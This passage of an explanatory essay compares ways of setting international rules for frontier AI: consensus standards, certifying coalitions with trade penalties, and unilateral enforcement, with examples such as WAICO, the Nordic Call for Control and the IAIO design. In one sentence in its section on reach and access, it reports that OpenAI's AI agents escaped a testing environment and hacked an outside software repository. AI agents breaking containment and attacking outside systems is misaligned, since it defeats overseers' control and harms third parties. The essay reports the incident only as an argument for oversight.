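# International agreements on frontier AI standards: certification by consensus, coalitions and unilateral enforcement

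## Standards, certification and enforcement: the basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with their training and deployment. A small number of companies in a few countries build these models, but people almost everywhere can use them. Many governments and researchers have called for rules that apply across borders, but they disagree about how to get them. One approach is to negotiate universal standards by consensus and then certify that states or companies comply. Another is to form a coalition that certifies its own members and penalises states outside it. A third is for a large power to write its own rules and enforce them alone.

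Suppose a laboratory in one country (the home state) plans to release a new model. Another government (the objecting state) believes the model would help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The home state's regulator disagrees, or has no power to intervene.

Under universal standards, the objecting state can ask the international body whether the home state's oversight still meets the agreed standard, and press for the withdrawal of its certificate. If no standard covers the danger, the objecting state has to propose one, which the home state can block. In a coalition, the objecting state and its partners can jointly refuse the model, and perhaps goods made with it, and stop selling advanced chips to the home state until its oversight passes the coalition's review. A state acting alone can ban the model from its own market, fine the laboratory's local subsidiary or refuse export licences.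 It needs nobody's agreement, but the pressure it can apply depends on how much the home state needs that market or those chips.

None of this gives the objecting state power to stop the release inside the home state. A ban at the border also does little once a laboratory lets anyone download a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point out that a release takes effect worldwide immediately through online access and open-source copies, and that running a finished model takes far less computing power than creating one. Governments would therefore want much of a standard to cover the months before release.

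### What a standard can cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards organisations and committees, publish many of the world's technical standards. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi use the two bodies' narrow definition, under which a standard is a document that sets rules or guidelines for repeated use and that a recognised body has approved by consensus. Other scholars also count the rules of industry consortia and other expert groups as standards. The wider sense is more useful for frontier AI, because companies and government institutes write much of the guidance. In this sense, a standard is any written requirement or method for judging a model, a developer or a state's oversight.

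Such a standard could first require developers to protect model weights and algorithms from theft during training. Trager and colleagues thought in 2023 that determined states could already steal them. The standard could also cover capability tests, in which case it would have to name the dangerous tasks to test for and set how much access testers get. Some tests only involve sending a model inputs and reading its outputs, while others need access to its internal parameters or training environment. Giving testers more access also makes it more likely that secrets will leak.

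Release conditions and incident reports come later in a model's life. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) lists standard protocols for deployment, scrutiny by outside experts and continued monitoring of a model's capabilities after release. It also cites a 2024 plan in which the US standards agency NIST counted incident response and recovery plans among the topics ready for standardisation. NIST judged that techniques for interpreting and explaining AI systems needed more basic science first.

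Some of these are process standards, which require a developer to follow a procedure, such as keeping an incident plan. Others are performance standards, which set a result that the model itself must reach. The same 2024 paper suggests that incident plans would suit an agreement that includes both the United States and China, while safety thresholds for models would suit a smaller group with similar values and a similar appetite for risk. This is a judgement with no negotiating record to support it, but two rivals can both keep an incident plan without agreeing on how much danger is too much.

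Most technical standards are voluntary until a government puts them into law. In the European Union, as Roberts and Ziosi explain, developers that follow standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC will have a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, so regulators will start by assuming that they comply. World trade rules also encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards, with a broad exception where a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim.

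### Certifying a model, a developer or a state

A laboratory that publishes its own safety report is vouching for itself, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary of the field, calls a declaration. The vocabulary reserves "certification" for a statement by a third party that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. Under this definition, even a regulator's approval may not count as certification, because the vocabulary groups regulators with the representatives of users. Writers on AI governance use the term more loosely, to mean a formal finding by an authorised body, public or private, that a standard has been met.

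The finding can concern a model, a developer or a jurisdiction, and the three certificates give quite different assurances.

A certificate for a model addresses the objecting state's worry most directly. It also goes out of date fastest, because developers update their models and, as Trager and colleagues note, other companies can build systems on top of a model that transform what it can do. ISO/IEC terms for handling this include surveillance, which means repeating the checks to keep a certificate valid; suspension, which restricts it for a time; and withdrawal, which revokes it.

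A certificate for a developer covers how the organisation works. For example, some companies have begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. This kind of certificate can cover models that nobody has built yet, though a well-run company may still release a dangerous model. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) reviewed the programmes and proposals of the time and advised designers to emphasise governance criteria of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and to adjust the technical criteria as the technology changes.

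In jurisdictional certification, a certifier checks whether a state has written an AI standard into its law and whether its regulator can enforce that law. Trager and colleagues propose this for civilian AI, with a new International AI Organization as the certifier, and borrow the idea from aviation, shipping and finance. In finance, their model is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, which assesses states against 11 "immediate outcomes" as well as the text of their laws. National regulators would deal with the companies, so a state with a leading laboratory would have less reason to fear that foreign inspectors would take the laboratory's secrets. Other states would get weaker assurance than from inspecting the laboratory themselves, because they would know only that a competent authority supervises it and would have to trust that authority's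 verdict on the model.

Accreditation is a formal finding that a certifying body is competent, impartial and consistent. In forestry, Trager and colleagues count more than forty organisations that certify wood producers against the Forest Stewardship Council's standards, all accredited by a single company. A private market in AI certification would need similar accreditation, because laboratories could otherwise seek out the most lenient auditor.

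Mutual recognition means that one authority accepts a certificate that another has issued. A large system already exists for ordinary products. Two international accreditation bodies completed their merger into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated on 1 January 2026. The new body will run one recognition arrangement in place of two, according to NATA's *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters* (2026). IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* describes how accreditation bodies evaluate one another against a common standard. The British accreditor UKAS sums up the aim as "accredited once, accepted everywhere", which spares exporters from paying for the same test in every country. Governments still choose whether to write the arrangement into their laws, and agreeing that an auditor is competent does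 not settle what the auditor should test for. If the objecting state thinks the home state's test for pathogen risk is too weak, a certificate showing that the model passed it will not resolve the objection, however competent the auditor.

### Decision rules

Whether the home state can block a standard depends on the decision rule of the body that adopts it. Unanimity and consensus, which are often confused, both give every state a veto, but they treat silence differently.

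The strictest form of unanimity requires every member to actively agree. Under the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, amendments to a few core provisions take effect only when all members have accepted them, so a member can hold up a change by doing nothing. Unanimity is less strict in the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states vote. Each state has a veto on sensitive subjects such as foreign policy and enlargement, but according to the Council's *How does the Council vote?*, an abstention does not prevent a decision.

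Consensus is milder still, because no vote takes place. Under a footnote to the WTO agreement, members have reached consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects. A government that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent, and an absent government cannot block it. Reform proposals have left this definition unchanged. South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026), an analysis from an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, explains that new procedural rules could add notice periods or refer deadlocked matters elsewhere, but could not alter the footnote.

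The WTO agreement also allows members to vote when consensus fails. Each member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority, though interpretations of the agreement need three-quarters of the members. Members value consensus, however, and *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025) finds that the 166 members have voted very few times in 30 years, including on Ecuador's accession. Anyone designing an AI body would have to consider how its members are likely to make decisions as well as what its charter allows.

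Under qualified majority voting, no single state can veto a decision. The Council of the European Union uses this rule for about 80% of its legislative work. A measure needs votes from at least 55% of member states (15 of 27), and those states must hold at least 65% of the EU's population. Other bodies protect their largest members through weighted votes or permanent seats. Trager and colleagues count consensus as another way to give some states more influence, since powerful states tend to do better under it in practice. Van den Bossche stresses that consensus gives small states an equal voice, though he adds "at least in theory".

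Under a majority rule with a right to opt out, the majority adopts a text that binds every member except those that reject it within a set period, so no state can block the rule for the others. The World Health Organization has an opt-out of this kind for its health regulations. Ministers told the UK Parliament that Britain had ten months to reject new amendments or enter reservations after the organisation notified states of them on 19 September 2024. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, the day before that deadline, according to Reuters' *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). Members had adopted the amendments by consensus in 2024, which shows that a government can let a text pass and still refuse to be bound by it. Many WTO amendments instead require members to opt in. Once two-thirds of members have accepted a change to their rights and obligations,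 it binds those members, and it binds each of the others only when that member accepts it.

ISO and IEC define consensus less strictly than the WTO does. Under their directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), it means general agreement, without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership judges whether such opposition exists. It has to hear the opponents and try in good faith to satisfy them, but their opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", and the work can continue without their agreement.

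The national bodies then vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes oppose it. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted. Since every counted vote is either for or against, the second condition requires at least three-quarters of them to be in favour. If 30 participating members vote, 22 for and 8 against, the draft fails because almost 27% oppose it. If two of the eight gave no technical reasons, only 6 of the 28 counted votes are against, or about 21%, and the draft passes.

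So an ISO or IEC "consensus standard" is not necessarily one that every state agreed to or could have stopped. The standards body of a laboratory's home state could lose the ballot on a test for pathogen risk. The laboratory could then ignore the test unless a government made it compulsory.

Whether negotiators reach deadlock, meaning that they cannot adopt any text, therefore depends partly on the decision rule in force. Under consensus, one determined objector can cause deadlock. Under a qualified majority, it takes a blocking group. Where states can opt out, the more likely problem is that a rule passes but does not cover the state that mattered most.

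### Who writes, who checks and who penalises

Governments can decide separately who writes an international AI rule, who checks compliance with it and who penalises a breach, but much of the argument over such rules treats these as a single choice. Trager and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they name standards, monitoring and enforcement as the essential elements of any regime. The objection that universal talks will never produce a text, for example, applies to one way of writing rules. It does not settle whether outsiders could inspect a laboratory or whether trade penalties would change the behaviour of its home state.

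| Combination | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who penalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule, one enforcer | All states, by consensus | An international audit body | One state, by closing its own market |
| Common rule, no enforcer | All states, by consensus | Each state reports on itself | Nobody |
| Coalition throughout | Coalition members, by qualified majority | The coalition's certifier | The members jointly, through trade limits |
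| Expert rule, one enforcer | National standards bodies, by ballot | Accredited private auditors | One state that has put the standard into its law |

Civil aviation already combines common standards with enforcement by individual states. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. ICAO audits each state's oversight of its airlines but does not impose penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes its own assessment of a country's oversight against those standards and can bar its airlines from the United States if the oversight falls short.

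Unilateral enforcement means penalties or access conditions that one state, or the EU acting as one, imposes on its own authority. In coalition enforcement, a group of states jointly penalises those outside its rules or denies them benefits. A coalition may write the penalty into its treaty as a non-party trade measure, a rule that restricts members' trade with states that have not joined. Export controls, which require permission before listed goods, software or services go abroad, can be used by a single state or a group. A coalition can also make the division between members and non-members less sharp through tiered membership, which gives groups of states different duties and benefits. For example, the home state might receive some chips in return for incident reports, and more once it opens its laboratories to testers.

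Each of the three steps can also have its own decision rule. States might require consensus to write a standard, because it will bind them, but let a majority decide whether a member has broken it. If findings of non-compliance also require consensus, the home state can veto a finding against itself, leaving the objecting state to act with allies or alone.

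## The case for universal standards agreed by consensus

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their regulation of frontier AI and keep advanced chips from adversaries. Jordan Ryan, a former UN assistant secretary-general, replied the same month in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026). Ryan agreed with Amodei about the size of the danger and agreed that governments need to be able to block unsafe models, but he objected to the closed membership. He argued that if the risks fall on everyone, the institutions that manage them have to include rivals from the start, whereas Amodei treats universal participation as a longer-term hope.

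### Reach, access and consent

Ryan first argues that harm crosses borders. A pathogen designed with a model's help would infect people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition. Many developing countries would suffer most, because their hospitals have little spare capacity, their infrastructure has weak cyber defences and their economies depend on a few digital platforms. In September 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave a similar reason for backing international oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In July, according to the same article, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. This happened during a test, so a government that only controlled which products entered its market could not have prevented it.

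Only a few countries have laboratories that can train frontier models, and an agreement among them would cover most of the immediate risk, so shared danger does not by itself show that every state must agree to the rules. Ryan's point is therefore a stronger case for including rivals than for giving every government a veto. The point would be stronger if training became cheap enough for laboratories to move to countries outside the agreement.

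Ryan's second point is that inspectors need access to the places where the risk is, which may be in countries that the coalition distrusts. A coalition can inspect its own members' laboratories, but an excluded government has little reason to open its own. The coalition would then know most about the laboratories it was least worried about. He cites the precedent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments designed for rivals as well as friends.

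The nuclear precedent gives his argument only limited support. The treaty lets the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them, and it does not oblige those five to accept the inspections it requires of all other members. An AI treaty on that pattern would require inspections everywhere except in the United States and China. The nuclear treaty also did not come out of a consensus. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of it, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it in 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The precedent shows that bitter rivals can agree on inspections and that most of the world will then join, but not that the most powerful states will let inspectors into their own most sensitive sites.

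Ryan also argues that governments will not cooperate with rules that others wrote for them. He says developing countries appear once in Amodei's essay, as recipients of benefits that the coalition might hand out. He thinks leaving other countries out is especially damaging for democracies, whose standing as rule-makers depends on letting others take part. He wants the General Assembly to open talks on verifying frontier AI before the next big advance in capabilities. He also wants the most exposed states to have a central part in setting standards for tests and reports. A body with wider membership than any coalition would have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them.

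### The managerial theory of compliance

The best-known academic support for the link between consent and compliance is the "managerial" theory that the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes set out in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They started from the observation that states keep most of their treaty obligations most of the time, even though other states seldom punish a breach. They argued that this is partly because a government can refuse to sign a treaty, so the treaties it does sign usually serve its interests to some degree. Officials then follow the rules by routine, since it takes effort to reassess each time whether compliance serves the state's interests. Governments also, in their view, broadly accept that they ought to keep their promises.

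Chayes and Chayes thought that when a state falls short of its treaty obligations, it is seldom cheating deliberately. More often the treaty is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or expertise to carry it out, or it needs more time to change its laws and economy. Sanctions do little to fix these problems and are expensive for the countries that impose them. Chayes and Chayes preferred to manage compliance through a treaty body that would collect regular reports, settle what unclear terms mean, arrange technical help and press lagging governments to explain themselves to the other members.

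Suppose the home state from the earlier example has promised to stop the release of any model that gives an amateur "significant help" in making a pathogen, and such a model comes out anyway. The home state may have understood "significant" differently from the objecting state. Its regulator may have nobody qualified to run the test. Or the government may know that the model fails, and allow the release because it does not want its laboratory to fall behind a foreign competitor. A clearer definition would solve the first problem and borrowed experts would solve the second, but neither would help with a government that breaks the rule on purpose.

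The main dispute is over how common that last case would be. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that good compliance records are misleading, because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. The more a treaty requires a state to give up, the more the state gains by cheating, and the more the treaty needs penalties to deter it. If they are right, the managerial approach could work for a duty to share incident reports, but would be much less likely to work for a duty to hold back a profitable model that a rival is about to match.

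Incapacity is also a weaker excuse for the states with leading AI laboratories, which matter most here and have more AI expertise than any others. But even their regulators cannot reliably enforce a limit on a danger that no one yet knows how to measure, however large their budgets.

The theory supports consent more than universality. Members of a coalition have also consented to its rules, so Chayes and Chayes would expect them to comply for the same reasons. Their argument is mainly an objection to how the coalition treats outsiders. A state that joins to escape a penalty did not help write the rules, and it may lack both the will and the staff to carry them out.

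### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The widest recent appeal for common rules from heads of government came on 21 September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement at the United Nations in New York. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and lists 22 leaders. They represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The Romanian outlet DCNews, in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*, instead reported 22 states. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were missing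 at the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

The leaders asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN member states to explore building on existing mechanisms to create an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

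The wording is vague. The leaders addressed their request for mandatory testing to companies, but testing is legally mandatory only if a government requires it. An institution that "enables" verification might send its own inspectors, or might only publish methods for national regulators to use. The leaders named no thresholds or decision rule, and committed UN members only to exploring the idea. Hindustan Times describes the statement as non-binding and notes that it creates neither a UN agency nor a global testing regime.

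Støre and Stubb have since been a little more specific. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison implies considerable powers. The IAEA's inspectors visit nuclear sites, and its board can vote to find a state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council. Stubb told Politico, in remarks that DCNews reported, that he too would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of its link to the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20, two much smaller groups of large economies, would take up the subject because they work in a more concentrated way than the UN. So even the sponsors of the Call are not committed to negotiating among all states at once.

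Interest has grown since the launch. Leaders from 31 countries took part in an online follow-up meeting, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. Romania, which had not signed in September, sent its foreign minister, who offered to share expertise and help develop common standards. Experts from interested states will now study ways of making AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. Attending a meeting is a much smaller step than accepting inspections, but the turnout suggests that many governments without a leading laboratory want some say in how other countries run theirs.

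### OpenAI's proposal for technical standards

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a narrower approach in which the United States would lead the development of technical standards for frontier AI. The standards would not require developers to get a government license to train or release a model.

Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had already described the international side of such an arrangement to G7 leaders in June. He asked for a forum that would establish "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give countries a place to cooperate, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He also argued that companies should not be left to handle AI safety alone. The leaders had a new reason to want a say, because days earlier a US government directive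 had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models.

Universal standards would have a fairly clear appeal for developers, because one accepted test is cheaper to pass than a different test in each country, and standards without licences let the company decide whether to release a model. Governments could compare results from different laboratories, and any of them could later write the standard into its own law. A narrow technical agreement is also easier to reach than an agreement to create a new institution with inspectors.

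But American leadership is hard to reconcile with the argument about consent. If people from one country write the tests, other governments receive finished tests to adopt, much as they would from Amodei's coalition. They would have more say if the tests went through an open body such as ISO, where national standards organisations vote on the drafts. And in the pathogen example, the objecting state might learn that the model had failed an agreed test and still have no means under the standard to stop the model's release.

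### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone furthest in building an organisation. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported the founding in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the Global South's call. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said at the opening of a conference in Shanghai on 17 July that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

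Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed the agreement article by article. The agreement covers only civilian AI. The organisation's functions include matching supply and demand for AI among members, helping them build capacity, encouraging open-source development, and aligning their strategies, governance rules and technical standards. He does not list inspecting laboratories or penalising members among them. Any state can apply to join, but the organisation's council must approve the application. A member can leave with at least a year's notice.

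Under Article 7, the council can take decisions at a plenary session only if at least two-thirds of its members attend. Members first try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, a proposal passes with a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

If all 29 signatories became members, the quorum would be 20. If exactly 20 attended and all voted, 14 votes would carry a decision (Magliveras gives 13, but that is just under two-thirds) and 7 would block it. If all 29 voted, 20 votes would carry a decision and 10 would block it. No member, including China, could veto a standard alone. The possibility of a vote would also encourage consensus, since a lone objector that knows it can be outvoted has reason to settle.

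The rule could give odd results at first, because the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. With three members, the quorum would be two, and if one of those two abstained, the other could decide alone. Magliveras warns that this would turn WAICO into something close to a bilateral arrangement, though the problem would disappear as more signatories ratified.

But China's influence may not depend on votes. As Magliveras notes, China devised the project and has so far carried it out, and the headquarters will be in Shanghai. The agreement also allows contributions from corporations and individuals if the council approves them and they do not distort the organisation's purposes. An AI developer could therefore help fund a body that writes standards for AI developers. Magliveras thinks that WAICO could adopt legally binding principles without a further treaty, and that UN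 negotiators would find such a text hard to ignore.

Governments can support both China's organisation, WAICO, and the Nordic initiative, the Call. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed the WAICO agreement in July and also appear on the list for the Call in September. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised WAICO in Shanghai. For states like these, with no frontier laboratory of their own, WAICO promises access to technology and the Call offers the prospect of independent evaluation.

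None of the three proposals is strictly for universal standards agreed by consensus. WAICO is open to all states but lets a majority outvote a minority, OpenAI's proposal would put one country in the lead, and the Call's sponsors have not settled how their institution would make decisions. The proposals' supporters evidently care more about broad participation than about giving each participant a veto.

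### What the UN bodies can decide

The United Nations already has two bodies devoted to AI. The General Assembly set their terms in August 2025, and both deal only with non-military uses. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting where governments, companies and other groups discuss policy. It held its first session in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027.

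The panel can choose what to study within its mandate and judge what the evidence shows. Its reports are meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. According to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), the panel published a brief on AI safety and the risk of losing human control on the day the Call was launched, and Guterres encouraged frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with its work. The panel cannot demand access to a model, set a binding threshold or order a company to delay a release. If a laboratory withholds its test results, the panel has to work with what others have published.

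The Dialogue has even less to decide, since its sessions end in a summary by the co-chairs. For the 2027 session, the co-chairs are also supposed to consult governments and seek common understandings on the priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy. Agreement on priorities could make it easier to agree on a standard later, but would not create one. Magliveras concludes that these UN initiatives cannot produce binding law, and he sees no discussion of an AI treaty.

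Speaking in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a "globally inclusive" framework for managing AI risk, backed by independent oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He cannot compel them to do so. The General Assembly could adopt a framework by vote, without waiting for consensus, but its resolutions on such matters are recommendations. It could also adopt the text of a treaty, which would bind only the states that ratified it. The Security Council can impose binding measures on any UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them.

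### Shared measurement before compulsion

The main objection to all these efforts is that none of the bodies can compel a state to stop a dangerous release, and negotiating the creation of a body with that power would take a long time. When the Call appeared, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argued that a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on undisturbed, as cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported. He thought the European Union and the US government could act at once by enforcing European law and existing laws against computer attacks, with heavy fines for companies and prison for executives.

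Supporters of common standards reply that governments have to agree on how to measure the danger before they can agree on what to do about it. For example, the signatories of the Call want states to meet when a model crosses a capability threshold. If the home state and the objecting state use different tests, they will disagree about whether the model has crossed it, and the meeting will begin with that dispute. Penalties would not settle the dispute and might make it worse, because each side would have more to lose from admitting that the other's test was better.

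Measurement is also easier to agree on than control. A government can help design a test without promising to obey the result, and rivals who would never accept a joint veto over each other's models may both want to know what those models can do. Ryan applies this reasoning to inspections. He concedes that verification is hard in biology and cybersecurity, and that talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001. He concludes that governments should start designing AI verification while there is still time to get it right.

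The history of nuclear testing gives his advice some support. In 1976, scientists from rival blocs began working together on ways to detect underground explosions, under the disarmament talks in Geneva. When diplomats negotiated a comprehensive test ban in the 1990s, they could draw on a monitoring system that experts had already tried out. But that took two decades, and the treaty has still not entered into force because several states that must ratify it have not done so. The monitoring network works anyway and has detected North Korea's nuclear tests, though it could not prevent them.

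AI is harder to measure from outside. Seismometers can detect an explosion from another continent, but evaluators can learn little about an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access. Measuring first therefore still requires someone with the power to make the laboratory grant access. In the pathogen example, the home state has that power. International pressure could persuade it to use the power, and the managerial theory gives some reason to expect success where the government is willing but lacks expertise, though a government that fears what the test would show can refuse.

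Spielkamp's proposal and the supporters' reply are compatible in one respect, since the European Union can keep enforcing its own law while experts work on a common test. It would also benefit from having one, because a regulator that fined a foreign laboratory for failing a widely accepted test would be harder to accuse of protectionism than one that had written the test itself.

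## The case for a coalition that certifies members and restricts trade with others

Under the proposals for universal standards, a government that refuses to let anyone test its laboratory's model loses very little. Advocates of a coalition want it to lose access to members' markets, advanced chips, or both. Trager and colleagues worked out the mechanics in 2023 in their plan for an International AI Organization (IAIO). They hoped it would eventually cover the world, and treated "club approaches", in which aligned countries set standards for themselves, as an alternative. But they also suggested starting with a small group of states, because a few governments can agree sooner and a functioning group may make a wider deal easier to reach. The founders would restrict trade with every state they had not certified, so the organisation would in practice begin as a coalition.

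### How a state would gain and lose its certificate

The plan needs a body that writes minimum standards for national regulators, a body that audits states against those standards, and laws in each member state that limit trade with states that fail the audit. Trager and colleagues support the use of trade restrictions by citing a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties miss their aims but those enforced through trade or finance do better.

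Suppose the home state from the pathogen example wants to join while its laboratory is still preparing the model.

The home state would first have to change its laws. Trager and colleagues sketch standards under which a state must license models, the companies that train them and large data centres. A laboratory would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Before training, it would tell the regulator what data, hardware and methods it planned to use, and the laboratory or an outside evaluator would assess the dangers. The company's licence would depend on its security and past compliance. Any data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would have to account for all the chips it bought and turn away unlicensed developers. This rule makes the others harder to evade, because a laboratory can hide a training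 plan more easily than the use of thousands of chips.

The IAIO's auditors would then examine the new law and the regulator responsible for it. For example, they might ask the regulator to show how it would confirm that a training run took place on the hardware the laboratory declared. If the home state had nobody able to do this, it could ask the IAIO to monitor the laboratory for it, but it would still have to impose any legal penalty itself.

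With a certificate, the home state could sell AI products in the other members' markets and would become eligible for their chips. In the stronger version of the plan, it would also have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. Trager and colleagues include this condition because governments usually prefer to let others take on the burden of punishing a violator. If the restrictions are already law in every member state, trade with a violator stops by default, and governments that want to spare it have to organise a change in the rules.

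Suppose that a new government in the home state, worried about a foreign competitor, tells the regulator to approve the model although it failed the pathogen test. The objecting state, already a member, complains to the IAIO. Trager and colleagues explain in much more detail how a state would earn a certificate than how it would lose one, but the process would probably resemble the one in aviation. The auditors would report a serious deficiency and offer experts to help correct it, and penalties would follow if the government did nothing. Once the IAIO withdrew the certificate, the other members would stop shipping chips and close their markets to the laboratory's products and to other companies' products that relied on its models.

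These penalties would not recall the model, and the home state would keep the chips it already had. The penalty therefore has to work mainly as a threat, before the government decides.

The threat is weaker against a large economy. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few important markets could lead other members to abandon the mandatory trade restrictions one after another. If the home state bought 2% of the AI products and chips that the other members export, those members could probably bear the loss. If it bought 20%, their exporters would lobby to readmit it on easier terms.

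### Why the certificate goes to a state

Trager and colleagues chose to certify states mainly to protect laboratories' secrets. A proper inspection would probably reveal a laboratory's algorithms, data preparation methods and training settings. Many believe that nuclear secrets once leaked through the IAEA. The national regulator would therefore act as a "firewall" and tell the IAIO only what it needs to judge the regulator. The regulator could also act faster than the IAEA, whose referrals to the UN Security Council are slow and political.

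The firewall does not solve the problem for those who write the standards. If a laboratory discovers how to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, the licensing threshold should fall from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, but the laboratory's home state can hardly argue for the lower figure without revealing that the discovery exists. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without explaining it, much as intelligence agencies give the IAEA findings without naming their sources. They concede that other governments would find an unexplained recommendation less persuasive.

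Others might also doubt a national regulator's verdict on its country's most valuable company. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared his agency's inspections to those of a lift company, and remarked that a sign saying the owner of the house had done the inspection might be less credible. Trager and colleagues quote him to explain why a state might invite the IAIO to monitor its companies. But they expect the leading AI states to inspect their own laboratories, and his remark applies at least as well to those states. A suspicious member could run its own checks on other countries, as the United States does in aviation, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that foreign monitoring of companies would be controversial and could make the IAIO's certificate worth less.

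Certifying a whole country also means that one reckless laboratory can shut every AI company in that country out of export markets. Careful companies would have a strong reason to press their government for a competent regulator. But the auditors might hesitate to impose so broad a penalty over a single model, and a government that expected this would not take the threat very seriously.

### Tracing AI inside traded goods

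The import restriction is hard to apply to some products. Trager and colleagues want members to require that any AI used in developing a product was trained in a certified state. A regulator can apply that rule to a chatbot fairly easily, since it knows which company provides the service. But if a carmaker used a model to help write its braking software, nothing about the finished car would show where the model was trained.

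Forestry has a similar difficulty, because certified timber looks the same as any other. The Forest Stewardship Council deals with this through chain-of-custody certification, which tracks the wood from one certified company to the next. For AI, every supplier would have to record which models its engineers had used. Suppose a phone has 100 suppliers, and each independently has a 1% chance of having used an uncertified model. The chance that none did is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so an importing country that applied the rule strictly would have to turn away most such phones. If it relied on suppliers' own statements instead, it would seldom detect violations.

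Trager and colleagues point out that developers can mark digital files to record their origin and reveal tampering. The marks help when the file itself is the product, but not when an engineer reads a model's advice and acts on it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products and say that export control systems would have to evolve.

Members could ban only the models and online services that an uncertified state's companies sell directly. They could enforce this narrower ban, but it would put little pressure on a state whose AI companies serve mostly domestic customers.

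The narrower ban might also be easier to defend under world trade law. Trager and colleagues think that members could justify restrictions under the exceptions for safety and for essential security interests. Some measures would have to pass a "necessity test", in which a World Trade Organization panel weighs how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. A ban on every product that an uncertified model had touched could fail on the last point. Trager and colleagues are also confident partly because the controls would follow internationally agreed standards, and a coalition of ten states would have more trouble claiming that its standards were international than a body with nearly universal membership.

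### Later designs

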